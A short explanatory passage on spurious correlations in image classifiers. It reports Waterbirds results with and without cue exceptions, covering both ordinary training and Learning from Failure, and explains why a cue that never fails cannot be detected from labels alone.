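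Trained networks also do worse when the training data has no exceptions. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual Waterbirds data, in which 95% of backgrounds match the bird, with a version in which all do. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% for ordinary training, and from 79.1% to 61.5% for Learning from Failure, a method that emphasises examples a cue-reliant model does poorly on. Without exceptions, Learning from Failure still beat ordinary training, possibly because some matching backgrounds are too faint to be useful, so the network has to rely on the bird.

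If the cue is tight and always predicts the label correctly, the labelled examples give no indication that it is the feature to avoid. Group labels cannot help either, because the groups that contradict the cue are empty. Training needs either some examples where the cue is wrong or other information about the cue, such as the annotations of irrelevant pixels used with Decoy MNIST.
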